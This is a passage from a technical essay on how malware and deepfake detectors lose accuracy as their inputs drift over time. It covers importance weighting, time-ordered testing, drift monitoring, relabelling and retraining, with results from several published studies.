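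Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Kang and colleagues did to measure the size of a shift. If the best such classifier gets 20% of old inputs and 30% of new inputs wrong, half the corresponding distance is $1 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$. For the bound, this classifier must come from a somewhat richer set than the detectors. Finding the best classifier is usually infeasible, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels for the new data. If $\lambda$ is large, no available classifier does well on both old and new data, and training on old data alone is unlikely to produce a detector that works on the new inputs.

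The bound also concerns the overall error rate, which barely reflects performance on rare outliers. Suppose outliers are 1% of inputs and a completely new kind replaces the old one. The distance term and the rise in the overall error rate are each at most 1 percentage point, but recall on outliers could fall from 90% to zero.

### Importance weighting

If developers know how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to training examples that have become more common. The expected loss on new data equals a weighted loss on old data:

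$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,L\right]$$

This assumes covariate shift, so the correct label for each input must stay the same. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, describes correcting a biased sample as a problem of this kind and cites theoretical guarantees for importance weighting.

For example, a training set might contain 90% daytime and 10% night-time photographs, while the deployed camera records equal numbers of both. Each daytime photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night-time one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the error rate is 2% by day and 20% by night, the unweighted average is 3.8% and the weighted average is 11%, which is the correct figure for the camera.

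Suppose a fifth of the photographs in deployment show fog and the training set has none. The weight for fog is 0.2/0, which is undefined, and reweighting the other photographs cannot provide an estimate of the error rate in fog. New kinds of outlier cause the same problem if they lie outside the support of the training data.

Weighting becomes unreliable even when the training data cover all the deployment inputs. If one training photograph in 10,000 shows fog and each foggy one gets a weight of 2,000, the estimate may depend on a single picture. If the inputs are Gaussian and their mean moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, $n$ weighted examples are equivalent, by a standard measure, to about $n e^{-\delta^2}$ unweighted ones. So 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 3,700 when $\delta$ is 1 and to about one when $\delta$ is 3.

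### Malware detectors and later software

Malware authors benefit from evading detectors, so the kinds of malware they release will probably change. Harmless apps also change as their developers add features. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets hides both changes.

Published malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99 when Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic test data had inflated such results. They tested three detectors on 129,000 Android apps. Kan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware.

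Under cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, a linear malware detector called Drebin had an F1 of 0.85, and a neural network using the same features had 0.84. When the two were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, their scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, whereas a new family that appears after deployment has no members in that set.

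Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, tracked the decline over a longer period, using about a million Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The table gives their results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
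| Held back from 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

A neural network performed almost the same, missing 2.5%, 52% and 64% of the malware. LightGBM's false alarm rate fell in both later periods, so an operator watching only that rate might have thought the detector was improving. The neural network's false alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 4.0% in 2016–17, then fell to 1.1%.

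The share of malware that LightGBM missed varied widely between years around these averages, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points in 2016–17 and 23 points after that. The decline was milder on an older dataset, where LightGBM missed 22% of malware in the year after training, 48% in the next year and 45% in the four years after that. About 37% of the apps in the larger dataset are malware, well above most estimates for Android, but this affects precision and F1 rather than recall.

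*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) added information about what apps do when they run and how their functions call one another. Its data come from the same archive of apps as the previous study's, and the two studies share several researchers, so the evidence is not fully independent. With only features from the apps' files, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.40 on apps from the middle period and 0.36 on the latest ones. The best combination of features raised F1 on the latest apps to 0.48 but did not help in the middle period.

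LightGBM's AUROC in the same tests fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.82 and 0.84. The detector still ranked most malware above most harmless apps, but much of the malware now scored below the threshold. F1 also depends on the share of malware, which may have contributed to its fall. Lowering the threshold would catch more malware but also cause more false alarms. Kan and colleagues got a similar result by raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data to 95%. Over four years of test data, missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 5,878, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

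### Deepfake detectors and newer fakes

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording generated or altered with AI. For a deepfake detector, genuine media are the normal inputs and fakes are the outliers. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had reported as possible fakes in 2024. Seven labellers traced original sources where they could and looked for signs of manipulation.

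The table shows AUROCs. The first three columns of figures are averages across three open-source detectors for each medium. For the third column, the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the new data and tested them on the rest.

| Medium | Original test data | 2024 collection | After fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
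| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The open-source detectors did little better than guessing on the 2024 collection. New generation methods explain part of this. Some videos appeared to come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on these than on the others. Fine-tuning on data that included such videos narrowed the gap to 5%.

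People often submitted items because they could not tell whether the items were real, so the new data are unusually hard as well as more recent. The audio results for commercial detectors are probably too high, because the labellers relied partly on such detectors when they could not find a source. Poor tuning lowered some scores. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better tuning raised the accuracy of one open-source image method from 63% in the original test to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector.

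*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test, using two versions of a collection of webcam videos. The second version has different people and newer methods of generation. A detector trained on the first version caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version but only 64.2% of those in the second, which the paper describes as about six months newer. Its false alarm rate rose only from 2.7% to 4.2%, so the new fakes mainly reduced recall. In the reverse test, a detector trained on the newer videos caught 97.8% of the older fakes, but the different set of genuine videos produced many more false alarms, with 24% of them flagged as fake.

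*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested existing detectors on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated and half were genuine images with misleading captions, matched by year. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the recall of two specialised detectors fell from 75% to 39% (RINE) and from 71% to 42% (B-Free). False alarm rates stayed roughly level, though at around 30%.

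Recall also fell for general models that can answer questions about images, with Gemma 3 dropping from 82% to 62%. These models had broader training, so part of the decline is probably due to fakes becoming harder to tell from photographs by any method. Gemma 3 had also helped to label the images, using the text of the posts and users' notes about them, which may have inflated its results.

The age of a fake may matter only because newer fakes tend to be less like the training data. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested this idea on 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. It reports that a detector's confidence was less well calibrated on generators whose fakes it detected poorly, and that release date had no significant effect after controlling for detection performance. For face swaps, which the detector handled well, the calibration error stayed between 0.01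 and 0.07 across generators released over seven years. With only 21 generators, the study could have missed a modest effect of age.

### Testing in time order and monitoring

Developers can measure this kind of decline before release by training on older data and testing on newer data. Kan and colleagues set three conditions for such tests: all training examples must predate the test examples, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same periods, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. When they broke the second condition, Drebin's F1 was only 0.30. A detector trained on harmless apps and malware from different years can learn to recognise the year instead of the malware.

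Time-ordered tests also show how quickly a detector declines. Drebin's F1 averaged 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in the third and fourth. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) runs a similar test on images, using 36 generators in order of release. Such tests predict future performance only if future changes resemble past ones, and their data also become outdated. *DF26* (2026) includes videos from commercial generators released as recently as early 2026, but it is a fixed snapshot.

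After release, developers can monitor for drift by using the classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, or by tracking the share of inputs that the detector flags. Both methods work without labels, but they don't identify the cause of a change. In the Gaussian example, the detector originally flags 13.6% of inputs. This share rises to 32.5% when normal scores drift, but falls to 7.1% when outliers become harder to detect and to 5.9% when they become rarer. An operator who sees a fall to 6 or 7% cannot tell whether there are fewer outliers or the detector is missing more of them.

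Comparing detectors that use different information might help reveal degradation. Kamol and colleagues found that detectors based on an app's files, behaviour and function calls agreed less as the apps became newer. A fall in agreement would be a warning, but detectors that all miss the same new malware would still agree.

### Relabelling and retraining

To distinguish a fall in attacks from a fall in recall, someone has to label new inputs, including some that the detector accepted, but few people are available to do this. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day arrive at Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 by hand.

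Even a random check of 80 accepted apps can reveal a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 apps are malware, and the detector misses 64% of them and flags 1.3% of the harmless apps. About 6.7% of the accepted apps are then malware, so the check would find about five. Checking only flagged apps would find none of the missed malware.

New labels also allow retraining. With only a few, developers have to decide how much to rely on older data. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimises a weighted error:

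$$\beta\,\hat R_{\text{new}}(h) + (1-\beta)\,\hat R_{\text{old}}(h)$$

For any classifier, the true weighted error differs from the true error on new data by at most $(1-\beta)(\tfrac12 d + \lambda)$. If $\tfrac12 d + \lambda$ is 0.4, a $\beta$ of 0.75 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. A larger $\beta$ lowers this limit but makes the result depend more on chance variation in the few new examples. In experiments on classifying opinions in text, an intermediate weight did better than using only old data, using only new data or weighting every example equally.

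Richings and colleagues found a similar trade-off for deepfakes. Updating the old detector worked better than starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs when they had new videos of only a few dozen people, but worse when they had about 100 people or more. The updated detector did especially poorly on avatar videos, which animate a single photograph and were absent from the old detector's training data. After fine-tuning on half of the new data, its F1 on avatars was 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the network first trained on photographs.

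Retraining assumes that the next outliers will resemble those that developers have just labelled. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) updated detectors as new generators appeared, then tested them on later generators. Even with the best updating strategy, the detectors did no better than guessing within three time steps. The decline was slower in the study of webcam videos, where AUROC was still 0.90 on the newer version, so how long an update stays useful varies considerably.

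### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

Inputs from actual use are plentiful and include the outliers that matter, but they arrive without labels. Developers can still learn from them by training a classifier to separate verified normal inputs from a batch of deployment inputs. Let normal inputs have density $p(x)$, and let outliers in use have density $q(x)$ and make up a share $\alpha$ of the batch. The batch then has density $m(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,q(x)$, so

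$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The left-hand side increases with $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio that developers cannot estimate from normal data alone. With enough data, the ideal classifier therefore ranks inputs exactly as it would if developers had labelled every outlier in the batch. This formalises Garov and Chaudhuri's suggestion that a detector could learn from batches of unlabelled inputs.

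The method needs enough outliers in the batch. In the Gaussian example, if 10% of the batch are outliers, inputs with a score of 3 are 9.9 times as common in the batch as among verified normal inputs. If only 0.1% are outliers, inputs with that score are just 1.09 times as common, and a classifier would need a lot of data to learn such a small difference.

It also assumes that normal inputs have not drifted since the developers verified them. If the mean normal score rises to 1 and the batch contains no outliers, inputs with a score of 3 are 12.2 times as common as before. The classifier would rate them as even more likely to be outliers than when 10% of the batch were outliers. Newly verified normal inputs would correct this, but verifying them takes the same scarce human labour as relabelling.
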